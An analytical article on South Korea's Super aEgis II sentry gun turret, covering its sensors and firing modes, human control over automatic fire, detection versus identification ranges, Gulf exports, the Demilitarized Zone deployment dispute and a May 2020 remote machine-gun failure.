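# DoDAAM's Super aEgis II gun turret and the Korean export of automated gun stations

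## Remote weapon stations, sentry guns and the decision to fire

The Super aEgis II is a South Korean gun turret that can find, track and fire on a person without a human pulling the trigger. DoDAAM Systems, a defence company in Daejeon, completed it in 2010 for border security. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) reported that prospective users feared mistakes and asked for safeguards. Citing DoDAAM, they added that every user at the time required a human to approve each shot. If that account is right, customers had a large say in how far the turret would act without a human.

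The turret is a type of remote weapon station, a powered gun mount with cameras that an operator aims and fires from somewhere else, such as the inside of an armoured vehicle or a bunker behind a fence. The idea is more than half a century old, according to StrategyPage (2020), a military news site, but armies bought few stations until the technology became dependable and affordable around the turn of the century. Norwegian peacekeepers took an early model by the Norwegian company Kongsberg to Kosovo in 1999. The US Army had ordered 1,700 stations by 2001 and 6,700 by 2007, mainly because gunners who stood in open turrets were killed and wounded out of proportion to their numbers. An operator under armour can no longer hear or smell the surroundings, but has night vision and a zoom lens. According to its product sheet *PROTECTOR RS6*, Kongsberg has delivered more than 24,000 stations.

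A sentry gun is a gun mount that detects and tracks targets by itself, and may also be able to fire by itself. It differs from a remote weapon station mostly in its software, since the mount, cameras and gun can be the same. Sellers do not keep the two categories apart. Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot*, an entry in an online arms catalogue, describes the turret as a "Remote controlled weapon station" and also lists "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety" among its features. Automatic fire here means firing that the software starts without a human approving that shot, not the rapid fire of a machine gun.

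Much of the demand for the extra software comes from guard duty. Very little happens at most perimeters, and people struggle to stay alert under those conditions. StrategyPage describes control centres where each operator oversees several turrets at once and the intruder on the screen is usually an animal.

### The steps of an engagement

An engagement, from the first sign of a target to the shot, has five steps, and a designer can automate each one separately.

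| Step | Remote weapon station | Sentry gun |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The operator notices something on a screen | Software picks out heat or movement |
| Identify | The operator judges who or what it is | Software classes it as a person, and seldom gets further |
| Track | The operator keeps the gun on the target | Software turns the mount to follow the target |
| Decide | The operator | The operator or, in automatic fire, the software |
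| Fire | The operator gives the command | The operator or the software gives the command |

Boulanin and Verbruggen describe intruder detection as a relatively unsophisticated function, which unarmed patrol robots in warehouses also perform.

Detection means knowing that something is there, recognition means knowing that it is a person, and identification, which is much harder, means knowing what kind of person it is, for example an armed soldier. The sentry guns in the SIPRI survey could recognise people but not identify them. Their software relied on pattern matching, a principle that has not changed since the 1970s. The program checks whether what the sensors pick up matches a stored template. The template may be a shape and a height for a tank, or a sound for a submarine. For a person it was mainly a pattern of heat and motion, so a soldier and a farmer walking towards the same fence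 would produce the same result.

The rate of false detections rose in bad weather and against cluttered backgrounds. Boulanin and Verbruggen gave two reasons for the slow progress in target recognition. Developers needed large sets of images showing their targets in many settings, and images of human targets were hard to find and often secret. Machine learning might have taught the software to tell military from civilian objects, but its behaviour on unfamiliar input was so hard to predict that work on using it for target recognition was still experimental in 2017.

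Better identification would not fully settle whether to fire, because an armed soldier may be surrendering, lying wounded or close to civilians. The weapons in the survey could not detect any of these situations, except that Samsung's SGR-A1 could reportedly detect when a person's arms were held high.

Once the software has aimed the gun at a target, firing automatically requires no additional camera or motor, only a program that is permitted to send the firing command. The same turret can therefore fire with or without human approval, so someone must decide whether to require it.

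### Three modes of human control

That choice is the weapon's autonomy setting. The usual terms for it come from a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Boulanin and Verbruggen adopted these terms for their survey.

With a human in the loop, the gun cannot fire until a human approves the shot. Israel's Sentry Tech, for example, reportedly alerts an operator to a person in the watched zone, and the operator takes control, can issue a spoken warning through the mount, and then decides whether to shoot.

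With a human "on the loop", the gun fires by itself while a human watches and can stop it. The guns that serve as a warship's last defence against missiles probably operate this way as standard, though Boulanin and Verbruggen can only assume this because little information about the rules for their use is public.

With a human out of the loop, the gun fires by itself and nobody supervises it in real time. Active protection systems, which destroy rockets and missiles aimed at a tank, come close to this, though the crew can switch the whole system off. One that reacts in 300 milliseconds, too fast for a human to approve or veto the shot, can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away. The Super aEgis II is unusual because it offers all three modes on one weapon.

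Outsiders often cannot tell which mode a weapon uses. The SIPRI survey covered 154 military systems with some automated targeting. In 50 of them the software only advised a human operator, who decided whether to attack, and 49 could attack without a human's direct involvement. Boulanin and Verbruggen could not establish whether another 31 attacked by themselves. The remaining 24 were almost all unarmed. A photograph or specification sheet may show that a gun can fire automatically, but usually only the army using it, and perhaps the manufacturer, knows which autonomy setting is in use.

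Human approval also does not always prevent mistaken attacks. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis Combat System aboard the American warship USS Vincennes, which is unrelated to the Korean turret, detected an aircraft and correctly showed the crew that it was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The officers were under stress and already believed that a combat aircraft was descending to attack them. They shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger airliner. Boulanin and Verbruggen conclude that human supervision can itself cause errors when crews lack training or when the display is too complicated to read in an emergency. The same concern applies to an operator who watches several turrets and may have to interpret a grainy thermal image at short notice.

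### Shooting at missiles and shooting at people

Systems that fire automatically at missiles and aircraft are old and common. American engineers built the first automatic air defence system during the Second World War, and by 2017 at least 89 countries had such systems, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen.

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, selects targets by how they move. Its computer calculates each object's path and speed, and the gun engages only those heading for the ship at a speed between two preset limits, which the crew can adjust. The computer does not identify the object or who launched it. This is usually acceptable because very few harmless things fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile. Operators of air defence systems commonly reduce the remaining risk by entering the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft to mark out zones where it is safe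 to fire.

Even with this type of gun, designers are more cautious on land than at sea. The shipboard Phalanx can also fire on fast attack boats, while its land-based counterpart, the Centurion C-RAM, engages only incoming projectiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute the difference mainly to the greater risk on land of hitting the wrong target or causing damage nearby.

Speed and trajectory are of little use for telling people apart, because a saboteur, a smuggler and a lost hiker all cross a field at about the same pace. All of them are also warm, so the heat and motion that a sentry gun measures can establish only that somebody is there. A human looking at the image must decide whether that person is a legitimate target, unless a prior rule treats everyone inside the zone as hostile. South Korea developed its sentry guns with the Demilitarized Zone in mind, the four-kilometre-wide strip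 that separates it from North Korea. According to StrategyPage, most of the people whom the South's sensors detect there are North Koreans trying to escape and gain asylum, and such a rule would treat them as hostile too.

A human guarding a perimeter also has more time to decide whether to fire than a ship's crew does. Most weapons that can fire automatically do so only when a human would be too slow. A ship's crew has seconds to respond to a missile, but a person on foot two kilometres from a gun needs more than twenty minutes to reach it. Urgency still matters somewhat at a perimeter, because an intruder with a rifle or rocket launcher could do harm from a distance, and the link between the gun and the control room could fail. But it is a much weaker argument for automatic fire there than at sea, so the case depends more on saving manpower.

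### Three models from two countries

In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen identified only three models of sentry gun for use against people: the SGR-A1 and the Super aEgis II from South Korea, and the Sentry Tech from Israel. They used open sources and did not claim to have found every weapon, so there may have been more at the time.

Samsung completed the SGR-A1 in 2006 for guard duty on the Korean border, and it had been retired by the time of the SIPRI survey. Accounts conflict on whether it could fire automatically. A 2008 study at California Polytechnic State University described a fully automatic firing mode, but a Samsung Techwin spokesperson said in 2010 that the robot could not fire automatically at what it detected. Boulanin and Verbruggen likewise reported that it could only alert an operator.

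The Sentry Tech, made by the Israeli company Rafael, dates from 2007, and Israel's armed forces have used it along the border with the Gaza Strip. A soldier in a distant control room decides whether to fire.

StrategyPage says the Super aEgis II was introduced in 2015, which is too late, since the technology press had covered the turret in December 2010. In the SIPRI account, it differs from the other two models because it was originally designed to carry out every step of an engagement by itself. However, Boulanin and Verbruggen found that in service all three models passed control to a human once they had detected someone. They suggested "weaponized autonomous surveillance systems" as a more accurate name.

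### DoDAAM

DoDAAM (도담시스템스), the company behind the Super aEgis II, grew out of the aircraft business. The trade magazine Aerospace (항공우주) traced its history in about 2007 in *선조들의 얼을 첨단 기술에 담는다* (roughly, "Putting the spirit of our ancestors into advanced technology"), a friendly profile of a member company. In the mid-1990s Samsung Aerospace, which was leading development of a South Korean jet trainer, set up an electronics team modelled on the Israeli defence company Elbit Systems. The team worked on the KF-16 fighter and the T-50 trainer. It reorganised when South Korea's aircraft makers merged their operations, and took its present form as DoDAAM in 2000.

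Guns were a small part of DoDAAM's business. At the time of the magazine profile, simulators brought in about 74 per cent of the business, aircraft electronics 20 per cent and robots 6 per cent. The company had built flight simulators for the F-4 and F-5 fighters, the T-50 and the UH-60 helicopter, as well as a trainer for crews of the Mistral anti-aircraft missile. Craft.co's *DoDaam Systems*, a 2026 business directory entry, lists an active private company in Daejeon under chief executive Choi Kyu Sun, with submarine simulators, airborne recorders and unmanned surveillance systems among its products. Neither the directory nor the magazine gives the number of employees or the turnover, and a directory entry is weak evidence that DoDAAM still sells gun turrets.

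DoDAAM's robots of 2007 included a smaller sentry gun, the aEgis, which carried a rifle or a machine gun. 항공우주 reported that it could detect an intruder at 1.2 kilometres by day and about 500 metres by night, and described it as a guard that opens fire automatically when something suspicious appears. It also had a semi-automatic setting, meant to prevent accidental shots, in which the gun fired only under the direction of a central control room. DoDAAM therefore had a form of human control over firing about three years before it completed the Super aEgis II. By 2007 it was also discussing exports with several countries in the Middle East.

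## The turret shown in 2010 and how it finds and hits a target

DoDAAM showed the Super aEgis II in 2010 at Robot World, a South Korean trade fair. The fair ran from 28 to 31 October, according to carlos-31 (2010) in the robotics forum post *2010 Robot World, Korean Robot Showcase*. The technology site New Atlas, then called Gizmag, looked at the turret there. Its December article, *South Korea's autonomous robot gun turrets*, described a gun tower that could find and lock on to a person in complete darkness.

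Parts of that article, and of most later accounts, closely match DoDAAM's sales material. Nearly every published figure for the turret seems to come from the manufacturer, so when the same number appears in several sources, it probably has a single origin.

### The aEgis family

Army Guide lists four DoDAAM gun mounts, all without dates. The names and feature lists suggest two sizes of mount, each in two versions.

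The first was the small aEgis, which Army Guide's *aEgis Robot* describes as a 25 kg mount for an ordinary M16 rifle or M60 machine gun. A labelled picture in 항공우주 shows the rifle held by a clamp with a triggering device, two cameras beside it, and a housing below for the motors, fire control and image processing. The gun could fire only forwards, and users could set the zone it guarded. The magazine put the gun's daytime firing range at more than 500 metres, about twice the range it gave for an ordinary soldier.

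The second version kept the same calibres but, according to Army Guide's *aEgis II Robot*, added software that tracks a target in the video image, a mechanism for loading ammunition remotely, and two options, a laser range finder and a gyroscopic stabiliser. The entry's details may not all be reliable, because it also contains a sentence about the cockpit of an F-4 flight simulator, evidently pasted in from the description of another DoDAAM product.

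The larger mount carried much heavier weapons. Army Guide's *Super aEgis I Robot* lists a 12.7 mm machine gun, a 40 mm automatic grenade launcher and a portable anti-aircraft missile, and gives the mount's weight as 120 kg without weapons. The Super aEgis II kept these weapons and added the stabiliser and most of the other improvements from the aEgis II.

| Model | Weapons | Weight without weapon | Detects a person by day / by night |
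|---|---|---|---|
| aEgis | M16 rifle or M60 machine gun | 25 kg | 2 km / 1.2 km |
| aEgis II | M16 rifle or M60 machine gun | Not given | 3 km / 2.2 km |
| Super aEgis I | 12.7 mm machine gun, 40 mm grenade launcher or portable missile | 120 kg | 3 km / 2.2 km |
| Super aEgis II | As Super aEgis I | 120 kg or under 140 kg | 3 km / 2.2 km |

By these figures, the Super aEgis II had no greater detection range than its predecessor, but its aim was steadier. The original aEgis's range is less certain. Army Guide also lists an extended version that detects people at 3 km by day and 2 km by night, while the magazine's figures, 1.2 km and about 500 metres, are far lower than those for either version. DoDAAM may have fitted better cameras over time, or the sources may define detection differently.

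DoDAAM also built an armed unmanned vehicle, the Athena. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe it as a version of the Super aEgis II on an unmanned ground system. However, the magazine 항공우주 lists the Athena among the company's robots of 2000 to 2005, at least five years before DoDAAM completed the Super aEgis II. Most likely, the name belongs to the vehicle, which carried other guns first. It is also unclear whether the Athena served in the Iraq war. The magazine credits the aEgis with service there, while Boulanin and Verbruggen mention an allegation that South Korean troops used the Athena, and add that very little public information exists.

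*Simulation based Design of a Mobile Surveillance Robot* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2007) gives the blind areas around a fixed post as the reason to put a sentry gun on wheels. One of the paper's five authors worked at DoDAAM's centre for unmanned systems. The team made a computer model of a rifle-armed robot, calculated how powerful the motors that turn and tilt it had to be, and wrote a control program to hold the gun on its target while the vehicle crossed rough ground. They then checked the program in a simulation. The Super aEgis II must also be held on target when a customer mounts it on a truck. The problem is milder on a tower, where the gun's recoil shakes the mount.

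### From the camera to the gun

The turret uses a colour video camera to find targets in daylight. The camera zooms in so that a distant person fills more of the picture, and software sharpens the image in fog, snow and rain. A laser illuminator can light the scene at night.

A thermal sensor sits beside it and needs no visible light. Every surface gives off infrared radiation according to its temperature, and the sensor turns the differences into a picture in which a person usually stands out from colder ground. It has a wide field of view for searching and a narrow one for a closer look. The detector is uncooled, which generally makes a thermal camera cheaper and simpler to maintain, but less sensitive, than one with a refrigerated detector.

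Software then detects movement in the video and tracks whatever moves. Once it has a target, a laser range finder measures the distance by timing a pulse of light there and back. The distance determines how high the gun must aim, because a 12.7 mm bullet takes roughly four seconds to travel 2 km and drops tens of metres on the way. An error in the distance sends the bullet over the target or into the ground in front of it. A person walking across the line of fire moves five metres or more in those four seconds, so the gun also has to aim ahead of them.

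The stabiliser uses gyroscopes to sense unwanted movement of the mount. According to New Atlas, it corrects the aim of both the camera and the gun after recoil pushes them off target. Small errors matter at long range because a gun that points one hundredth of a degree to the side misses by about 35 cm at 2 km, more than half the width of a person.

Electric motors turn the mount through a full circle without limit and tilt it from 20 degrees below the horizontal to 60 degrees above. Because of the lower limit, a gun mounted ten metres up a tower cannot aim at ground closer than about 27 metres. Boulanin and Verbruggen give the speed of the drive as 60 degrees per second in both directions, while Army Guide gives 60 for tilting and 90 for turning. At the lower speed, the gun takes three seconds to face the opposite way. Both speeds are far higher than it needs to follow a pedestrian, since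 someone walking past 1 km away crosses less than a tenth of a degree per second. A fast drive is useful for switching between targets and for following the vehicles and aircraft that the heavier weapons can also engage.

The standard weapon is the 12.7 mm machine gun, with the 40 mm launcher as an option. Ammunition loads remotely, so nobody has to stand beside the gun to ready it. The catalogue line "Independent / Dependent Operation for Sensor and Ammunition" seems to mean that the cameras can move separately from the gun, which would let an operator look at someone without pointing a weapon at them.

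A network cable connects the turret to the control room, and a wireless link is optional. According to Army Guide, DoDAAM's control station has alarm lights, a digital map, a panoramic view, a recorder for 4 to 16 video channels, and a microphone and speaker. StrategyPage reports that a loudspeaker on the turret can deliver a spoken warning to people 3 km away. A separate manual setting lets the operator take over quickly in an emergency. The firing mode determines whether the operator must also approve each shot.

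Sources disagree on some basic specifications, and the Army Guide entry for the Super aEgis II gives two values each for the zoom (30x and 35x), the weight without a weapon (120 kg and under 140 kg) and the height (786 mm and under 760 mm). The first number in each pair also appears in the entry for the Super aEgis I, so whoever compiled the page probably carried it over from the older model. The better figures for the Super aEgis II are therefore 35x and 140 kg, which both New Atlas and Gizmodo Australia use. A typical 12.7 mm machine gun adds about 38 kg and a box of a hundred rounds about 16 kg, so a turret ready to fire would weigh nearly 200 kg.

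### What the detection range means

DoDAAM claims that the Super aEgis II detects a person at 3 km by day and 2.2 km by night. The night figure is for the thermal sensor, and the day figure is presumably for the day camera. Boulanin and Verbruggen repeat both figures with the word "supposedly". StrategyPage reports that DoDAAM and the South Korean military tested the sensors extensively and that detection worked at up to 3 km, but it gives no test results.

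The published detection figures for the turret include neither a false-alarm rate nor a probability of detection, so they describe its sensors incompletely. *Performance Modelling of Electro-optical Devices for Military Target Acquisition* (Das and Singh, 2019) treats detection as a problem of finding a signal in noise. The software, or the person at the screen, has to set a threshold above which a fluctuation in the picture counts as a target. A lower threshold finds more real intruders but also raises more false alarms, so a manufacturer can lengthen a detection range by tolerating more false alarms.

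The turret's range figures are not tied to any weather conditions either. In the model that Das and Singh built for the Indian defence ministry's research organisation, an average thermal device could recognise a tank at about 3.5 km in clear conditions but at only about 2 km in poor ones. The model did not cover DoDAAM's sensor, and a tank is larger than a person, but if the turret lost the same proportion of its range, its 2.2 km at night would shrink to less than 1.3 km. Visibility also depends on the difference in temperature between target and background, so a person is much harder to see against desert sand close to body temperature than against frozen ground in a Korean winter.

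The Johnson criteria can be used to estimate the gap between seeing that something is there and knowing who it is. John Johnson, a US Army scientist who worked on night vision, devised them in 1958. *Resolution requirements and the Johnson criteria revisited* (Leachtenauer, 2003) describes how Johnson showed observers military targets through viewing devices and increased the distance until they could barely identify, recognise or detect them. He then put a pattern of bars in the same view and made it finer until the observers could only just tell the bars apart. From this he measured the detail each task required as the number of line pairs (one dark bar and one light bar) that would fit across the target's narrowest dimension.

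*History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015), a review for the American research centre Sandia National Laboratories, reports that observers needed about 1 line pair across a target for an even chance of detecting it, 4 for recognising it and 6.4 for identifying it. With the same optics at the same zoom, the number of line pairs across a target is inversely proportional to its distance, so an observer who needs four times as much detail must wait until the target is at a quarter of the distance.

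Suppose, then, that DoDAAM's figures are the distances at which one line pair fits across a person.

| Task | Line pairs needed | By day | By night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 3,000 m | 2,200 m |
| Recognition | 4 | 750 m | 550 m |
| Identification | 6.4 | About 470 m | About 340 m |

These distances illustrate the gap and are not measurements of the product. They also assume an even chance of success, which is a poor standard for a decision to shoot. Later researchers extended the criteria to other probabilities with a formula that Leachtenauer reproduces. If x is the number of line pairs across the target divided by the number needed for an even chance, the probability of success is x^E / (1 + x^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7x. A 90 per cent chance requires 1.75 times as many line pairs as an even chance. In the example, that reduces the identification distance to about 270 metres by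 day and just under 200 metres by night. An observer with an even chance of detecting a person at 3 km would have only about a 2 per cent chance of recognising one at that distance.

The result depends heavily on what DoDAAM means by detection. Its catalogue uses the term "Human Detection", and if this means the turret can recognise a target as a person at 3 km, the same arithmetic puts identification at about 1,900 metres by day and 1,400 metres by night. The criteria are also rough. Johnson's margin for identification ran from 4.9 to 7.9 line pairs, which alone turns the daytime figure of 470 metres into a range of 380 to 610 metres. According to Sjaardema and colleagues, the criteria were a simplification that nobody at first expected to be used outside the army's night-vision branch. The criteria describe human observers looking mostly at vehicles, so they fit an operator at a screen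 better than they fit DoDAAM's software.

In the studies compared in Leachtenauer's review, observers needed from 3 to 44 lines across the target to identify aircraft, because success depended on whether they could see the feature that set one type apart from another. In one experiment, 15 observers had to name six fighter aircraft on a television screen. Confusion between the A-4 and the F-4 accounted for 44 per cent of the errors when the aircraft faced the camera, but only 8 per cent in side view. A soldier and a civilian may likewise differ only in a small feature, such as a badge or a slung rifle, that is visible from one side and hidden from the other.

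### Explosives and uniforms

The Super aEgis II detects people by heat and motion, neither of which distinguishes a soldier from a civilian. A thermal image doesn't show colour, and the print on a camouflage jacket largely disappears because the whole cloth is at about the same temperature. Two reported features would do more than detect heat and motion, but there is little evidence for either.

The first claim is that the turret can sense explosives under a person's outer clothing. Boulanin and Verbruggen state this as fact, but their only source is a 2015 BBC article by the journalist Simon Parkin. None of the sensors in the specifications could do it reliably. A thermal camera measures the surface temperature of the clothing. A thick vest might show up as a cool patch at short range, but so would body armour, a water bottle or a padded coat. Scanners that can image through fabric, such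 as the millimetre-wave machines at airports, work at close range and would be of little use at hundreds of metres. They also show an object's shape, not what it is made of. The catalogue offers a "Various Sensor Package for Needs", so a customer might have ordered something extra, but the claim needs better support before anyone relies on it.

According to the same BBC article, DoDAAM was still working on the second feature, a software update that would tell friend from foe by the features of the target's uniform. The day camera records colour and shape, so it could be used for this if the target were close enough. In the worked example, one line pair at 3 km covers about half a metre, the width of a person. A shoulder patch 10 cm wide would fill one line pair at 600 metres and four at 150 metres. Larger features, such as a helmet or the overall colour of the clothing, would be visible from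 further away but are less distinctive. The thermal sensor would be of little help at night.

A program that recognised uniforms perfectly would still misidentify some people, such as infiltrators in the other side's uniform and civilians in army surplus. Neither the Army Guide entry nor the press descriptions of the turret mention uniform recognition as a working function, and it is not known whether DoDAAM ever finished it.

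### How far the gun reaches

Press reports often treat the turret's detection range as its lethal range. Gizmodo Australia wrote that it could lock on to a person and fire on them at 3 km. *New Machine Gun Kills from 2 Miles*, Cleary's video report on Military.com, described the turret as designed to repel attackers from up to 3 km away. Both reports mention locking on to a person at that distance, which means that the cameras and motors keep following the person, not that a bullet would hit them.

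The gun's reach is shorter. StrategyPage puts the effective range of a 12.7 mm machine gun at up to 2,000 metres for area fire, which means covering a patch of ground with bullets. It says the turret's sensors allow the gun to hit an individual at that distance with its first burst of four or five rounds. That would be remarkable, but StrategyPage cites no test for it, and the same article dates the turret's launch five years too late. The 40 mm launcher probably reaches about as far, since common models have a maximum range of a little over 2 km. Machine-gun bullets that miss remain dangerous for several kilometres more, so what lies behind the target also matters.

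Despite these doubts, the gun can probably hit people well before an operator can tell who they are. In the worked example, someone walking straight towards the turret by day comes within range of the gun at 2,000 metres, but the operator can identify them only at about 470 metres. Walking from the first distance to the second takes about 18 minutes at an ordinary pace.

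## Who bought the turret and where it has been installed

Known reports name only two foreign buyers, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar. No English-language account gives a contract, number of turrets, price or delivery date for either country. Korean newspapers or company accounts may contain more, but no such record has been found. Sources also disagree about whether South Korea's army bought the Super aEgis II.

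### Sales to the Gulf

The first report of a sale dates from December 2010, when New Atlas wrote that DoDAAM had been exporting units as far afield as the UAE. That is surprisingly early, since DoDAAM had completed the turret that same year and shown it to the public in late October. Some of the exported units may have been older models, because the company had been discussing exports with Middle Eastern countries since about 2007, when it was promoting the smaller aEgis. StrategyPage (2011) wrote in April that South Korea had exported some Super aEgis IIs to the UAE, but it gave no source and may have repeated the earlier report.

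The 2015 BBC article by Simon Parkin is the source for naming Qatar as a customer. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite only that article when they report that Qatar and the UAE use the turret to protect air bases and some critical infrastructure, and their map marks both as countries that "allegedly" use sentry guns. They also cite it for DoDAAM's statements about how its customers set up the turret, so the list of customers probably came from the company too.

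No known report names a new buyer after 2015. In 2020 StrategyPage mentioned "several Persian Gulf nations" that protect military facilities with the turret, which could mean a third customer or only the two already known. Some Gulf arms purchases are better documented. *UAE to upgrade IFV fleet with Guardian 30 unmanned turrets*, by White and Binnie, reports that the Spanish company Escribano announced a UAE order for 516 remote weapon stations for armoured vehicles, but did not disclose the price.

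DoDAAM's orders may have been too small to attract notice. StrategyPage calculated in 2011 that 16 or 17 towers with 12.7 mm machine guns, about one every three kilometres, could cover Israel's 51-kilometre border with Gaza. The Super aEgis II carries a gun of the same calibre. At that spacing, an air base with 15 kilometres of fence would need five turrets, or a few more if buildings and dips in the ground blocked the view. A few dozen turrets could therefore protect several bases in both countries. DoDAAM's assurance that every user requires human approval for each shot may cover only two foreign customers and a small number of guns.

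### Guarding an air base

An air base suits a sentry gun better than most sites. Its perimeter is fixed, so engineers can choose where each turret stands, measure distances in advance and find the hollows that its cameras cannot see into. The base also has mains power and network cables, which the turret uses as standard. Army Guide lists a 220-volt supply, with 24 volts as an option.

Staff and visitors enter through the gates, so few people have a reason to approach the fence on foot, especially at night. A repair crew, a herder or a lost driver still might, so an alarm does not always mean an attack.

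The turret can also make long guard shifts easier. StrategyPage describes Korean and Israeli software that classifies moving objects as people, animals or vehicles, which is useful even if the gun never fires.

Heat and dust are harder on the equipment in the Gulf than in Korea. Dust can coat the lenses and get into the gun's moving parts, and the turret has no one beside it to notice. The catalogue entry for the Super aEgis II lists an environmental standard as "MIL-STD-8107F", apparently a misprint for MIL-STD-810F, which Army Guide gives for the original aEgis. This American military standard describes laboratory tests for conditions including heat, sand, dust, humidity and vibration. Buyers and makers choose which tests to apply and their severity, so the label alone does not show that the turret passed a desert test. The entry also lists MIL-STD-461E, which limits electromagnetic interference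 and matters near an airfield's radars and radios.

A fixed gun also needs protection from gunfire because an attacker can learn exactly where it is. Israel's Sentry Tech sits on an armoured tower about five metres tall, under a cover that stays closed until the operator opens it. StrategyPage writes that users usually mount the Super aEgis II in concrete towers for the same reason.

### The dispute over the Demilitarized Zone

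In December 2010, New Atlas wrote that it had "no word" on whether the turret was in use in the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ). Four months later, StrategyPage wrote that South Korea had been installing Super aEgis II towers along the zone, where human operators controlled whether the guns could fire. Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote in 2017 that neither this turret nor Samsung's SGR-A1 had ever been fielded in the DMZ, because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons there. A claim that the turret was tested in the zone also circulates online, with the BBC article cited as its source.

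Some of the disagreement may be about wording. South Korea keeps guard posts inside the DMZ, but its main fence runs outside the southern edge. A turret on that fence would be along the DMZ but not inside it, so the 2011 article and the SIPRI survey could both be accurate.

The armistice is nevertheless weak evidence that the guns were never inside the demilitarized zone, because South Korean soldiers keep heavy machine guns at guard posts there regardless of its terms. The Korea Times' *South Korean soldier accidentally fires machine gun at inter-Korean border* (2025) reports that on 23 April 2025 a soldier at one of these posts accidentally fired a round towards North Korea from a K6, the army's 12.7 mm machine gun. The military had to broadcast a message telling the North it was a mistake. The Korea Times (2026) reported that such accidents with loaded machine guns had happened often at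 front-line posts, and quoted a Joint Chiefs of Staff official who said that keeping weapons loaded was the standard principle there.

The SIPRI survey also cites an article that seems to contradict it, "Machine gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ", published in 2010 by the American military newspaper Stars and Stripes. The survey uses the article as a source on the SGR-A1, so the robots were probably Samsung's. If the headline is accurate, at least one of the two Korean models did reach the DMZ.

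StrategyPage's evidence for the Super aEgis II is no stronger. In a 2011 article, it first says that the towers carry a 12.7 mm machine gun or a 40 mm grenade launcher, then that the Korean towers use a 5.56 mm machine gun, "although some are said to have 12.7mm machine-guns". The Super aEgis II's listed weapons do not include a 5.56 mm gun, but the original aEgis and the SGR-A1 both used one. StrategyPage may therefore have combined reports about different guns under one name.

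In 2020 StrategyPage went further, claiming that the South Korean army had bought most of the Super aEgis IIs for use on the DMZ, but it cited no contract or number. It also wrongly dated the turret's launch to 2015, contradicting its own earlier article, which described towers already going up in 2011.

On this evidence, South Korea probably tested a sentry gun on the border around 2010, and Samsung's is the more likely model. The Super aEgis II could plausibly have been tested there, since DoDAAM built it for border security and StrategyPage reports extensive trials with the South Korean military, though it does not say where they took place. StrategyPage is the only source for the claim that the army bought it in large numbers.

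Reports of Korean gun turrets in Iraq also need to be matched to the right model. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the South Korean army deployed the SGR-A1 experimentally in Iraq and Afghanistan. But in 2004, two years before Samsung completed the SGR-A1 and six years before the Super aEgis II, the Military.com item *Armed Drones Rolling to Iraq* pointed readers to pictures of South Korean troops using remote-controlled machine-gun turrets in Iraq. The item does not name the manufacturer, but DoDAAM's original aEgis is a good candidate, because the trade magazine 항공우주 credited it with service in Iraq and Army Guide bills it as the "First Deployed Intelligence Combat Robot".

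### The gun that failed in May 2020

On 3 May 2020, North Korean soldiers fired on a South Korean guard post in the DMZ at Cheorwon, on the central front. The South Koreans tried to shoot back with a remotely fired K6, but it did not work. In June, StrategyPage identified the weapon as a Super aEgis II. If that is right, the turret was in service inside the DMZ and failed in its only publicly known engagement.

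Details from military officials had appeared on 13 May in the South Korean newspaper Asia Economy. Yang, in *Remote K-6 Did Not Operate During GP Response Fire*, blamed a malfunction of the firing pin ("GP" stands for guard post). A longer article by Yang gave this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:41 | Soldiers hear impacts on the outer wall and feel the vibration |
| 7:45 | Everyone at the post is ready for combat |
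| 7:51 | The deputy commander finds three bullet marks |
| 7:56 | The battalion commander orders return fire |
| 8:01–8:04 | The post's commander tries to fire the K-6 remotely, without success |
| 8:13 | The regimental commander orders fire from a K-3, a lighter machine gun, and soldiers shoot 15 rounds |
| 8:18 | The division commander orders soldiers to fire a K-6 by hand, and they shoot another 15 rounds |

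The soldiers found a fourth bullet mark at 8:05. The shorter article puts the regimental commander's order at 8:03 and the longer one puts it at 8:13, so the exact times are uncertain.

The South Korean military regarded the North's fire as an accident, and Yang quoted an official who mentioned the timing of a shift change and soldiers walking around without helmets. The Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper* nevertheless called the fire a provocation.

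According to the military, the firing pin had broken. This metal rod strikes the primer, the small charge at the base of a cartridge that sets off the rest. Without it the gun cannot fire, even if the mount's cameras, motors and software all work. The remote system was meant to let soldiers shoot from a control room without exposing themselves, but the assistant gunner had to attempt emergency repairs on the spot three times, and all of them failed.

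Neither article explains how soldiers fired a K-6 by hand about 15 minutes after the remote attempt failed. They must have replaced the pin or used a second gun, unless the fault was in the remote firing mechanism.

Automatic fire would have made little difference. The soldiers spent 15 minutes establishing what had happened and waiting for the first order to shoot, and a gun with a broken pin cannot fire in any mode. Sentry gun software is also designed to detect people moving across open ground, and the soldiers' target was another guard post.

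Yang's articles describe a system for firing a K6 from a control room, but they do not name the maker of the mount or mention the Super aEgis. Several companies could have supplied such a system. *Guns & Artillery Systems*, a brochure from the South Korean arms manufacturer SNT Dynamics, lists both the K6 and a remote weapon station among the company's products. Hanwha Defense, another South Korean manufacturer, developed a station to carry the K6 on the marines' amphibious vehicles (Kim, Dominguez and Cazalet, 2021). A short post on a veterans' blog, DMZ War's *Misfire in the ‘Z; Weapon Likely Unfamiliar to Many DMZ Vets*, describes the gun in another accidental shooting as a "KR-S", a remotely fired version of the American .50-calibre machine gun. The blog is a weak source and does not name a manufacturer either.

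StrategyPage's account of the failure gives little reason to trust its identification of the mount. On 7 June, more than three weeks after the Korean press had reported the broken pin, it wrote that South Korea had not revealed the cause and might never do so. It suggested that the sensors might have detected nobody to shoot at, which does not fit a failure during an attempt to fire by remote control. It also described all the return fire as small-calibre, although half of the 30 rounds came from a 12.7 mm K-6. The maker of the failed mount remains unknown, so the incident is not evidence about the Super aEgis II's reliability.

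### Use against people

No known report shows the Super aEgis II shooting a person in any firing mode. StrategyPage wrote in 2020 that people had entered the prohibited zone around exported turrets in "a few incidents", but did not say where or when these happened, or whether anyone fired. It said it was "unclear" whether the turret had ever hit anyone while firing automatically.

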